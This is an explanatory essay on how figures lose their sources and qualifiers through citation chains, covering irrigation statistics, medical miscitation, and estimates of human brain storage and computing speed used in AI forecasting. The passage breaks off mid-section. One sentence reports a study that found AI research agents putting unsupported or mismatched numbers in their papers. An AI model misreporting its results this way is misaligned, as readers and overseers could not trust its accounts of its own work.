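# How unsourced numbers spread through AI forecasting and risk debates

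## How a number becomes separated from its source

Debates about artificial intelligence draw on a small set of numbers, including the storage capacity and computing speed of the human brain, the chance that AI causes human extinction, and the electricity a chatbot uses to answer a question. Forecasters build models on these figures, and journalists and policy writers repeat them, usually after they have passed through several other publications. Some have no published measurement or calculation behind them. Others originally came with conditions that later writers left out. The problem is older than AI, and most of the good evidence on its causes comes from other fields, chiefly medicine.

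In agriculture, for example, it is very common to read that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops and takes 70 percent of the fresh water that people withdraw. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) collected 3,693 documents that make one of these claims or are cited for it, and traced the citations back. Between 60 and 80 percent of the citation paths ended in a document that had no supporting data or didn't contain the number. The earliest primary source they found for the 40 percent figure was a calculation by L'vovich, which is cited only once in the network they traced. L'vovich used assumed land use and crop yields to calculate that irrigation would have to supply 40 percent of the grain in the year 2000. When Puy and colleagues repeated the calculation with current data, they found that the share of wheat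 and maize grown under irrigation could be anywhere from 18 to 50 percent.

### Terms, and five faults

The provenance of a figure is the record of where it came from, how someone obtained it and what others have done to it since. Its pedigree is a separate grade for how good its basis is. A figure is unsourced if its chain of citations ends without a measurement, a derivation or a documented judgement that yields it. A familiar example is the claim that a human brain can hold 2.5 petabytes of data. A citation cascade is a series of texts that repeat a claim by relying on earlier repetitions instead of returning to the evidence. A qualifier is a condition stated with a figure, such as its range, population, time span, definition or degree of doubt. L'vovich's 40 percent was about grain and the year 2000 and depended on his assumptions, but the sentence in circulation omits all these qualifiers.

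An unsourced figure may still be roughly right, but readers have no way to tell. The 70 percent figure for water, for example, is well within the range of 45 to 90 percent that Puy and colleagues calculated.

Five different things can go wrong with a figure's provenance:

- No source exists. The citations run out in texts that give the figure as common knowledge, and nobody can name a person who worked it out.
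- The source gives no derivation. An identifiable author did publish the figure first but never explained how to arrive at it, so readers can neither check it nor bring it up to date.
- Later writers read an assumption as an estimate. A modelling assumption is a value that someone picks so that a calculation can run. An economist who sets growth at 2 percent to illustrate a formula has not predicted 2 percent growth.
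- The source says something else. Authors have cited a 2014 United Nations report on water and energy at least six times for the 40 percent irrigation figure, which is nowhere in it.
- The figure is out of date. Aquastat, the United Nations database that irrigation authors cite most, has carried its values for irrigated grain forward since 1995 without an update.

When a source does not support a number attributed to it, a mix-up may be more likely than invention, though readers tend to suspect invention. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compares the numbers in papers by AI research agents with the agents' own files. Human annotators found 53 numerical claims without proper support. Of these, 47 were real values from a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and six were missing from the files.

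### How a claim loses its qualifiers

In the 1970s, the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described how statements lost their qualifiers in a laboratory that isolated brain hormones. Their chapter *An Anthropologist Visits the Laboratory*, from *Laboratory Life* (1979), sorts scientists' written and spoken statements into five types. The type depends on what they call modalities, which are phrases that comment on a statement, such as "it is generally assumed that" or a dated reference. The table applies these types to an invented case in which an engineer named Ferris inspects the water pipes in two districts of a city one August.

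| Type | Form of the statement | The invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conjecture, common at the end of papers and in private talk | "Going by two districts in August, the city might be losing something like 20 percent of its water." |
| 2 | A claim that draws attention to the state of the evidence | "Ferris's inspection suggests that the city loses about 20 percent of its water, though few meters were working." |
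| 3 | An assertion inside a reference or a phrase such as "reported that" | "Ferris reported that the city loses 20 percent of its water." |
| 4 | The assertion alone, as in a textbook | "The city loses 20 percent of its water." |
| 5 | No statement, because insiders take the matter for granted | A planner multiplies the reservoir's output by 0.8. |

Ferris's inspection was the only one anyone made. The planner's spreadsheet omits the month, the two districts, the broken meters and the word "might", and the figure no longer even looks like a claim that someone could dispute. No writer had to lie for this to happen. The 70 percent figure for irrigation has reached the same stage. According to Puy and colleagues, it is a numeric input to a land-surface model called CLM4.5, which uses it to calculate how moist irrigated soil should be.

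Latour and Woolgar did not regard this as misconduct. They saw getting colleagues to drop the modalities as the aim of scientific work, and argued that a result becomes useful to others when they stop arguing about it. One paper from the laboratory received 62 citations from 53 papers between 1974 and 1977. Thirty-one used its conclusion as a fact in an introduction, four papers confirmed it with new data, and one raised doubts. The five types therefore cannot distinguish a sound fact from an unsound one, because the wording changes in the same way for both.

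They add that a reference can weaken a statement, because it reminds the reader that a particular person produced it, or strengthen it, because the statement no longer looks like a bare assertion. References probably strengthen numbers more often than they weaken them. "Twenty percent (Ferris)" looks better supported than "twenty percent", even to a reader who will never open Ferris. An unstated assumption can also become a conjecture again, as happened when a scientist in the laboratory objected that "we cannot be sure" what a colleague's assay was measuring. Anyone who traces a figure to its origin is doing much the same thing.

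### What studies of citation have found

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces a single medical claim through its literature. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also forms in the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis and injures them. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed for every English-language paper that addressed the claim and found 242, with 675 citations between them concerning it. He marked which papers contained primary data and classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked his extraction for 17 percent of the papers.

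Ten papers had data on the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and they received 94 percent of the 214 citations to primary data. The other six, whose data weakened or refuted the claim, received 6 percent. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them. They saw no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Other authors neither rebutted these results nor cited them.

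The claim spread through papers that had no data on it, which Greenberg calls "amplification". Four reviews by one research group had 95 percent of all the citation paths running through them. He also found hypotheses that came to be stated as facts through citation alone, which he calls "transmutation". One paper had proposed that certain protein deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first. Nine of the 37 citations for this claim about timing were to papers that did not discuss it.

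Greenberg's count of 220,553 supportive citation paths is less dramatic than it sounds. A new paper that cites a review adds a path for every chain that leads on from that review, so the count will grow very large in almost any field where people cite reviews. The 94 to 6 split is the firmer result. Greenberg chose the claim himself, from his own specialty, and studied belief in it without testing whether it was true.

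Others have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* looks at surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In a network of 72 papers, an article questioning whether the operation works received two citations. In *Pseudoaddiction*, Greene and Chambers (2015) examined the idea that patients who appear to be addicted to opioids may only need better pain relief. By 2014 the idea had appeared in 224 medical articles, none of which had tested it empirically.

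The best-known case of a lost qualifier concerns opioids. In January 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 39,946 hospital patients whose records they reviewed, 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among those, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, or about one in 3,000. Their conclusion that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history referred to patients treated in hospitals.

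*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) examined every article that had cited Porter and Jick's letter up to March 2017, with two reviewers independently judging how each one used it. It found 608 citations, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other letters from neighbouring issues of the journal. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72 percent) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81 percent) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* gives some examples. In 1998 one author declared that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". In 2014 a study on morphine for cancer patients correctly repeated Porter and Jick's figure of four cases among 11,882, but used it to support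 a claim about medical opioid addiction in general, rather than among hospital patients.

Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern of citation contributed to the North American opioid crisis. Their count cannot establish that, because it covers only what authors wrote, not what doctors read or prescribed. The journalists' association similarly calls much of the blame placed on the letter supposition. Doctors were also hearing the reassurance from other sources. In 2007, the manufacturer of the opioid OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

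Hand counts cover one claim at a time, so critics can object that the chosen claim was an unusually bad case. In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) tried to measure how much accuracy is lost in citations across science. Using about 42 million full-text papers, they trained software to find sentences that report a result from a single earlier work. The software then found the best-matching sentence in that work and scored the pair from 1, for completely different claims, to 5, for identical ones. Most of the 13 million pairs scored around 3.5. Scores were higher when authors cited their own work, their own field, recent work or open-access papers. Papers with more senior first authors scored lower.

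To see what happens when a claim passes through an intermediary, Chen and colleagues compared about 50,000 matched pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair come from the same year and field and cite the same claim from the same original. One cites only the original, while the other also cites an intermediary, meaning a third paper that itself cites the original. Fidelity to the original was 0.06 points lower in the papers that also cited an intermediary. Where the intermediary had reported the original poorly, the later paper tended to do so too. MIDAS's *Citation Fidelity*, a summary of a talk that Chen gave at the university, adds that faithful intermediaries did no damage.

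A difference of 0.06 is tiny on a scale from 1 to 5, but it may understate the problem. The comparison group must include some authors who took the claim from an intermediary and cited only the original, which would shrink the gap. The software also always picks the most favourable match in the original, so its scores tend to be generous. The most important cases are hidden in the average, because a sentence that omits "in hospital" differs from the original by two words and could still score well. On the other hand, authors who cite a review alongside the original may be writing broader sentences, and matching on year and field does not rule that out. Chen and colleagues also warn that a low score is not the same as a miscitation, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

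### Why repetition adds so little

Readers naturally trust a figure more when they see it in twenty places than in one, but whether they should depends on how the twenty authors got it. Suppose a careful measurement is four times as likely to produce a certain figure if the figure is right as if it is wrong. One such measurement multiplies the odds that the figure is right by 4, and a second, independent one raises the combined factor to 16. An author who copies the first result without checking it would have copied it whether or not it was right, so the copy leaves the odds unchanged.

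Repetition is slightly stronger evidence if authors occasionally check the figure. If an author always repeats a true figure and would catch and drop a false one with probability *c*, each repetition multiplies the odds that the figure is true by 1/(1 − *c*). With a 5 percent chance of catching an error, one author multiplies the odds by about 1.05 and twenty by about 2.8, which is less than the one original measurement does. Even 2.8 is too high, because it assumes that the twenty checked separately and that we would know about anyone who checked and dropped the figure. People who drop a figure usually publish nothing about it.

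Copies are also hard to recognise. In each of the two irrigation networks, about 30 percent of the documents were endpoints, where a chain of citations stops, which made it look as if many people had arrived at the figures independently. Puy and colleagues found supporting data in about 1.5 percent of those endpoints. In Greenberg's network, two of the four authoritative papers probably reported mostly the same data, without citing each other. Latour and Woolgar had noticed that a result is more persuasive when it appears a second time. The scientists they studied sometimes dismissed a peak on a chart as noise, then accepted it as a substance when it reappeared under circumstances they took to be independent.

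Shared mistakes can reveal copying. Gwern Branwen's *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, a list of academic legends that Branwen tried to trace, describes a study of 148 papers that cited both a well-known textbook and an article whose title the textbook got wrong. Twenty-three percent of the papers repeated the wrong title. Other researchers have guessed from the spread of misprints that as many as 80 percent of authors do not read the papers they cite, though Branwen thinks that figure is too high. The same reasoning applies to numbers. People who estimate an uncertain quantity independently get different answers, as Puy and colleagues did when they varied the datasets. If thousands of documents give exactly 40 percent, that is a reason to suspect a common source.

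Corrections can spread in the same way. Branwen's list includes the story that spinach got its reputation for iron from a misplaced decimal point, which a 1981 article told to debunk a myth. A later investigator found no decimal error behind the spinach figure and suggested that the article's author had picked up the story from *Reader's Digest*. Someone else then discovered that the magazine did print the story, but eight years after the article.

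### The case for not checking

It can still be reasonable to repeat a figure without checking it. Nobody could do research or write a news story if they had to re-derive every number in it, and the journalists' association says that checking every reference in a study is neither possible nor reasonable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that intermediaries save a great deal of time. Greenberg accepts that many widely repeated medical beliefs rest on sound data, and that authors repeat them because they trust the published opinion of expert colleagues. Checking can also take considerable effort. Until 2010, a doctor who wanted to read Porter and Jick's five sentences had to find the printed issue.

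A choice that is sensible for each author can leave everyone worse off. Economists call the result an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view and set aside whatever they might have found out for themselves. Each person who joins makes it harder for later investigators to discover whether the view was sound. Greenberg thinks the β amyloid literature he studied may be an example.

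How much this matters depends on how the figure is used. Authors mostly cite the 40 and 70 percent figures for irrigation in the first lines of an introduction to show that their topic is important, and checking them would not change the study that follows. Checking matters more when an argument or model relies on the figure as a premise. But someone who uses it that way will usually find hundreds of citations for it, and cannot easily tell that earlier authors skipped the check because their own studies did not depend on the figure.

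## Brain memory: from 10 terabytes to 2.5 petabytes

People who compare AI systems with humans often want to know how much data a brain can hold. Three answers circulate widely: 10 to 100 terabytes, one petabyte, and 2.5 petabytes. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, and a byte is eight bits. People usually estimate the brain's capacity by multiplying its number of synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, by the number of bits each might store. Each of the three figures therefore implies a certain number of bits per synapse, which makes it fairly easy to check.

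### A reply to a reader's letter

The earliest known statement of the 2.5-petabyte figure is in *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?* (2010), a short reply by Northwestern University psychologist Paul Reber to a reader's question in *Scientific American Mind*. Reber wrote that the brain has about one billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, for a total of more than a trillion connections. If each neuron could help with only one memory, he wrote, the brain might hold a few gigabytes. But he said that neurons combine so that each one helps with many memories, "exponentially increasing" the capacity to around 2.5 petabytes, enough for three million hours of television.

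The numbers don't fit together, because 2.5 petabytes is 20,000 trillion bits, and a trillion connections would each have to hold 20,000 bits, or about a page of text. The neuron count is also far too low. The usual figure is about 86 billion, as Gizmodo's *If your brain were a computer* notes. AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, estimates in *Information storage in the brain* that a human brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses. Even with that many, 2.5 petabytes would require 63 to 111 bits per synapse, and the measurements described below found fewer than five.

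Reber's only explanation for the jump from gigabytes to petabytes is that neurons combine. Combining neurons does exponentially increase the number of states a network can be in. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible settings, and eleven have 2,048. But storage capacity is the logarithm of that number, so ten switches store ten bits and an eleventh adds only one more.

Confusing the two can produce very large numbers. Techdirt's *Brain Still Has A Bit More Memory Than Computers* reports a study that put the brain's capacity at 10 to the power of 8,432 bytes. There are about that many ways to choose 1,000 neurons out of 100 billion, so the figure is probably the number of possible sets of partners for a single neuron. Recording which set a neuron has takes about 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes.

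The figure can be traced to Reber, but it has no published derivation. Multiplying 2.5 gigabytes by 1,000 twice gives the same number. This is only a guess at what he did, and it is hard to see why anyone would multiply by the number of connections a second time.

Reber wrote that the brain's exact capacity is difficult to calculate and that we do not know how to measure the size of a memory. Asked, in effect, whether people who lived much longer could fill their brains, he said he wasn't sure. Neatorama's *What is the Maximum Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?*, an early repetition, copied the paragraph with the figure and omitted the one with the doubts. A commenter there soon objected to the paragraph's count of one billion neurons, saying the brain has over 100 billion. Gizmodo's quotation starts later, at "neurons combine", so its readers saw the 2.5 petabytes without the neuron count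 that might have made them suspicious.

### "Most computational neuroscientists"

In April 2012, after North Korea's state media called the president of South Korea an "underwit with 2MB of knowledge", the online magazine *Slate* asked how many megabytes a brain can store. The Dish's *The Human Mind's Raw Capacity* reproduces a passage from Forrest Wickman's answer, which says that "most computational neuroscientists" tend to estimate between 10 and 100 terabytes, though the full range of guesses runs from 1 terabyte to 2.5 petabytes. The passage does not name a neuroscientist, a survey or a paper. The 2.5 petabytes is probably Reber's figure, which had appeared in a magazine column two years earlier and was now presented as the top of the range of expert opinion.

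Wickman multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each to get 100 trillion synapses, which would hold 100 terabytes at one byte per synapse. He gave no calculation for the lower end of the range, 10 terabytes, though one bit per synapse would give 12.5 terabytes.

He also listed several reasons for doubt, which survive in a long copy of the article on a parent's blog, Random Questions Kids Ask's *How many megabytes does my brain have* (2015). A synapse might store more or less than a byte. Several synapses might be needed to convey one piece of information, in which case the estimate could be much too large. Some synapses seem to process information rather than store it, and the brain's support cells might also store some. The excerpts on The Dish and in Never Yet Melted's *How Many Megabytes of Data Can the Human Brain Contain?* (2012) both end immediately before these caveats.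 The Never Yet Melted post says that *Slate* had consulted "the experts", but the excerpt doesn't identify them.

The parent copied all the caveats but still read the estimate carelessly, telling the child that the answer was one million megabytes. That is one terabyte, the lowest guess in Wickman's range and a tenth of the lowest estimate he attributed to most neuroscientists.

### The Salk Institute's petabyte

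The one-petabyte figure is different because it comes from publicity for a real measurement. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) studied how precisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. Strength correlates with synapse size, and in particular with the volume of the spine head, a small knob on the receiving neuron. The team, mostly from the Salk Institute in California and the University of Texas at Austin, used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 287 complete spines.

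In a few places, the same nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals, so they should be the same size if the brain adjusts strengths with perfect precision. Any difference in size indicates how imprecise the adjustment is. Bartol and colleagues analysed 17 pairs, ten from the block and seven from two other rats, and found that the typical variation within a pair was 8.3 percent of the mean.

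The remaining steps are a calculation. The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues treated two sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in experiments on perception. With 8.3 percent variation, each size then has to be about 17 percent larger than the one below it. The number of steps that fit into the range is

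log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26,

and a synapse that can take any of 26 sizes can store log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. The threshold is a matter of choice, but it makes little difference. At 76 percent there would be 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

The paper's main text does not mention petabytes or give an estimate for a whole brain, human or rat. The petabyte figure and the whole-brain estimate came from the Salk Institute's press release, *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* (2016). Terry Sejnowski, a senior author of the study, said in the release that the measurements "increase conservative estimates by a factor of 10 to at least a petabyte".

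The measurement supports neither the petabyte nor the factor of 10. If a human brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses, and each stores 4.7 bits as in the rat, the total is 106 to 188 terabytes. A petabyte would take about 1,700 trillion synapses, which is five to nine times as many as the brain would have.

The factor of 10 seems to come from the number of synapse sizes. Neuroscientists had previously sorted synapses into small, medium and large, and 26 sizes is about nine times as many. In the release, Bartol claims only "10 times more discrete sizes". But three sizes already correspond to 1.6 bits, so the estimate of storage rose by a factor of three. The release's headline gives a tenfold increase in capacity, although a few paragraphs later the release gives the earlier belief as one to two bits.

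Sejnowski did not say which conservative estimates he meant. If he meant the popular 100 terabytes, multiplying by 10 gives a petabyte. But that estimate assumed eight bits per synapse, so a measurement of 4.7 bits should have reduced it to about 59 terabytes. A mix-up between bits and bytes would also explain the petabyte figure, since 180 to 320 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each would hold 0.85 to 1.5 petabits. Both explanations are speculative.

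The figure changed again within days. Times of San Diego's *Salk finds brain's capacity equal to a pentabyte of data* (2016) credited it to the scientific paper and misspelled the unit. Popular Science's *The Human Brain Could Store 10 Times More Memories Than Previously Thought* (2016) warned that human synapses might differ in size from those of rats. It also reported that another neuroscientist had told a San Diego newspaper that the true figure might be three to five petabytes.

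Scientific American asked Reber for comment for its article *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*. He praised the reconstruction and said it added significantly to our understanding. But he called it almost impossible to quantify the information in a human brain, and said that nobody really knows how to scale up from the strength of synapses to complex processes such as speech and emotion. The article does not mention that he had once given an estimate himself. Bartol also said that a precise measurement of whole-brain capacity was still a long way off.

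### Later estimates, and another "10 times"

Members of the same group have since revised the 4.7-bit estimate. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the block of rat hippocampus with a method that doesn't need the 69 percent threshold. They sorted all the spine heads by size into bins, each as wide as the typical variation within a pair, and found spines in 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4. Because some sizes are more common than others, a synapse could store 4.1 bits, compared with 4.6 if all 24 sizes were equally common. At 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse, a human brain with 180 to 320 trillion synapses would store 92 to 184 terabytes.

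Samavat and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier method tended to overestimate the number of sizes, because it assumed that spines fill the whole range without gaps. It was also sensitive to outliers. Adding one large spine from an older dataset would have raised the count from 26 sizes to 39, but the same spine adds only one size with the new method.

The publicity did not reflect the lower numbers. In the Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), Sejnowski credited the new technique with showing that the brain has room for "10 times more information" than scientists had believed. A reader who remembered the 2016 release could reasonably conclude that the estimated capacity had risen tenfold twice. Mensa's *The brain can store nearly 10 times more data than previously thought*, a reprint of a Live Science story, also makes the claim in its headline, but the article explains that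 the team had reached a similar conclusion before and that it's unclear how a result from a tiny piece of hippocampus would scale to a whole brain.

Other methods give lower estimates. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, a comparison across mammals, estimates 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, and 2.7 to 2.8 for spine volumes in the rat hippocampus. At those values, 180 to 320 trillion synapses would hold 43 to 136 terabytes. The capacity may also change over time. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that strengthening the synapses in part of a rat's hippocampus increased how much they could store.

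### How the figures reached debates about AI

AI Impacts published its page on brain storage in July 2015 and last updated it in November 2020. The page cites Wickman for the view that computational neuroscientists generally put the brain's storage capacity at 10 to 100 terabytes, and repeats most of his caveats. AI Impacts then applied his method of one byte per synapse to its own synapse count, which gave 180 to 320 terabytes. It still adopted 10 to 100 terabytes as its best guess, "based on this being the common view among computational neuroscientists".

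AI Impacts explained that it did not know how to adjust the neuroscientists' range because it could not tell from Wickman's article whether they disagreed about the assumptions or about the number of synapses. Deferring to experts is sensible in that situation if they exist, but the page's only evidence that they do is Wickman's sentence. AI Impacts gave a consensus among unnamed people precedence over a calculation it had carried out itself.

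AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) then used this range to estimate the cost of storing everything in a human brain. It states that the brain probably stores 10 to 100 terabytes, without mentioning Wickman or the missing experts. At $30 per terabyte, it puts the cost at $300 to $3,000, or between 0.7 and 7 cents an hour if the hardware lasts five years. AI Impacts put the cost of matching the brain's computation at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, which makes storage cheaper by a factor of at least 70,000.

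That conclusion hardly depends on which memory figure is used. Storage would cost 12 to 22 cents an hour for 180 to 320 terabytes and about $1.70 for Reber's 2.5 petabytes, still a tiny fraction of $4,700. But AI Impacts also mentions a wider range, in which brain-level computing might cost as little as $3 an hour. At that price, the cost of storage would matter for 2.5 petabytes but not for 100 terabytes.

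Reber's figure spread less formally, through a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum with many posts about AI risk. One commenter had searched the web and seen 2.5 petabytes in many places. They thought it surprisingly high but plausible, partly because they recalled that AI systems have much less memory than the brain. Anyone who then used the figure to show that AI systems have too little memory would be arguing in a circle. When another reader asked whether the calculation had an original source, the commenter named "Reber (2010)" and added that secondary sources such as *Scientific American* had often reported it. Someone then posted a link to the *Scientific American* page, which was Reber (2010) itself, a four-paragraph column and not a study.

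### What "capacity" means

Some older estimates differ from these by much more than a factor of 250, because they measure other things. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) reviews two of them. The mathematician John von Neumann arrived at 10²⁰ bits, or 12,500 petabytes, by estimating all the nerve impulses in a brain over a lifetime. Using this figure for memory assumes that the brain keeps a record of every impulse, and Merkle considered it almost certainly too high.

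In a 1986 paper, Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, used memory tests rather than the brain's physical structure to estimate how much people remember. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, which allowed Landauer to subtract lucky guesses. He then divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying and got close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

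Of the figures here, only Landauer's is based on tests of what people remember, though extending it to a lifetime takes some assumptions. People forget things after the last test, which would make the estimate too high. The experiments didn't cover skills such as riding a bicycle, which would make it too low. Merkle thought the estimate was accurate to within a factor of ten or so. The psychologist Westbury (2015) recalls a 2002 conference talk in which Landauer used a different technique to estimate how much a person knows about words and got 4 × 10⁸ bits, or about 50 megabytes. Westbury found this implausibly low.

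More recent work on behaviour also points to small numbers. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that humans process information at about 10 bits per second. Somebody who kept all of that for 80 years would accumulate roughly three gigabytes. But they also estimate that the senses collect at least a gigabit per second, and a full recording of that over the same 80 years would fill over 300 petabytes.

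The table shows how many bits each synapse would need to store for each estimate to be right, assuming 180 to 320 trillion synapses.

| Estimate | What it counts | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, 10⁹ bits | What people can show that they remember | 0.000003 to 0.000006 |
| Wickman, 10 to 100 terabytes | Synapses, at up to one byte each | 0.25 to 4.4 |
| Salk Institute, 1 petabyte | Synapses, by an unpublished calculation | 25 to 44 |
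| Reber, 2.5 petabytes | Neurons in combination, by an unpublished calculation | 63 to 111 |
| Von Neumann, 10²⁰ bits | Nerve impulses in a lifetime | 310,000 to 560,000 |

The measured values of about 2 to 5 bits fit the top of Wickman's range best. This is partly luck, because his calculation assumed too many bits per synapse and too few synapses, and the two errors roughly cancel.

Even a correct count of synapses and bits would not settle how much a brain can remember. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting the possible states of a synapse gives an upper bound, which only an observer with direct access to every synapse could reach. A brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons. In the theoretical analysis *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, the capacity of a large number of on/off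 synapses grows only with the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many synapses would store ten times as much. But Samavat and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, since synapses may also store information in ways that don't show up in their size. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) starts from the premise that no framework yet exists for quantifying the information in a network's connections, and proposes one for a simplified type of network.

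Some neuroscientists doubt that the question has a useful answer. In Live Science's *Can your brain run out of memory?*, the Boston College neuroscientist Elizabeth Kensinger says there is no meaningful limit to how much the brain can store. The anatomist Michelle Spear (2026) argues in *Headspace* that the brain filters information and does not fill up like a container.

The choice of meaning can reverse the conclusion in debates about AI. Merkle took Landauer's few hundred megabytes to suggest that a machine with human abilities would need little more hardware than people already had in 1988, if they knew how to organise it. The LessWrong commenter, using a figure 20 million times larger, thought that AI systems still had far too little memory.

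## Synaptic operations per second in the human brain

Estimates of the brain's computing speed start from the same synapse count as estimates of its memory. The common formula multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of nerve impulses each receives per second. Each impulse received counts as one unit of computation, called a synaptic operation. A brain with 100 trillion synapses, each receiving one impulse per second, would perform 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second.

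Nobody has measured either number across a whole living brain, and results from the formula range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷. Joseph Carlsmith collected many of these results in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts in neuroscience and other fields. He also quotes the inputs earlier writers used, so their results are fairly easy to check.

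### What counts as an operation

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a common measure of a computer's speed. A floating-point operation (a FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A synaptic operation is an event in a cell, and no fixed number of FLOPs is equivalent to it. To convert synaptic operations into FLOPs, you have to assume how many FLOPs it takes to reproduce whatever matters about the arrival of an impulse. You also have to assume that everything else the brain does, such as learning, adds little to the total.

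The simplest assumption is one FLOP per impulse. An impulse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can represent that with one addition. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar instead assumes about 50 FLOPs, mostly because the effect of an impulse rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil assumes 1,000 calculations in his highest estimate.

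Another assumption is that a computer can ignore a synapse while no impulse is arriving. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and a step of one millisecond, that takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, regardless of how often the neurons fire.

Carlsmith points out that "operation" has no general meaning, and writes that "you can't just pick a thing to count, and count it." Ion channels, the tiny gates in a neuron's membrane, open and close far more often than impulses arrive at synapses, so counting openings and closings would give a much larger number.

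### Seven estimates from 1989 to 2017

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle called the usual units of computer speed not quite appropriate for brains and suggested synapse operations per second instead. Carver Mead's *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) used the formula to compare the energy efficiency of brains and computer chips. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas published a version in 1996. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used it to work out when computers would be powerful enough to match a brain. Kurzweil's 1999 and 2005 books and the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book contain three more versions.

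The table gives their inputs. For Freitas, Kurzweil and Tegmark, the last column refers to the passages that Carlsmith quotes.

| Estimate | Synapses | Impulses per second | Result per second | Source for the firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10¹⁶ synapse operations | A neuroscience textbook |
| Mead, 1990 | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 10¹⁶ "complex operations" | None |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 10¹⁴ bits, or about 10¹² FLOP/s | None |
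| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 10¹⁷ operations, at 5 bits per impulse | None |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations | None |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁴ | 200 (implied) | 10¹⁶ "synaptic transactions" | A reset time of five milliseconds |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | None |

Mead's total doesn't match his inputs. Ten impulses per second at each of 10¹⁶ synapses would make 10¹⁷ operations per second, and Carlsmith suspects an error somewhere. Freitas converted bits to FLOP/s by dividing by 64, because large supercomputers of the time worked with 64-bit numbers. The name of the unit also changes from row to row. Merkle, Kurzweil and Tegmark all multiplied the number of synapses by a rate, but Merkle called the results "synapse operations", Kurzweil called them "calculations" and Tegmark called them "FLOPS".

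### Where the firing rates came from

Merkle's rate of 10 per second is the best-documented rate in the table. He cites the 1985 edition of Kandel and Schwartz's *Principles of Neural Science* for it, but he doesn't give a page number, although he does for several less important facts, such as the number of fibres in the optic nerve.

Bostrom gives no source for 100 per second. In a note he says the estimate assumes a time resolution of 10 milliseconds, "corresponding to an average firing rate of 100 Hz" (100 times per second). But time resolution and firing rate are different quantities, since a simulation can update a neuron 100 times a second even if the neuron fires once a minute.

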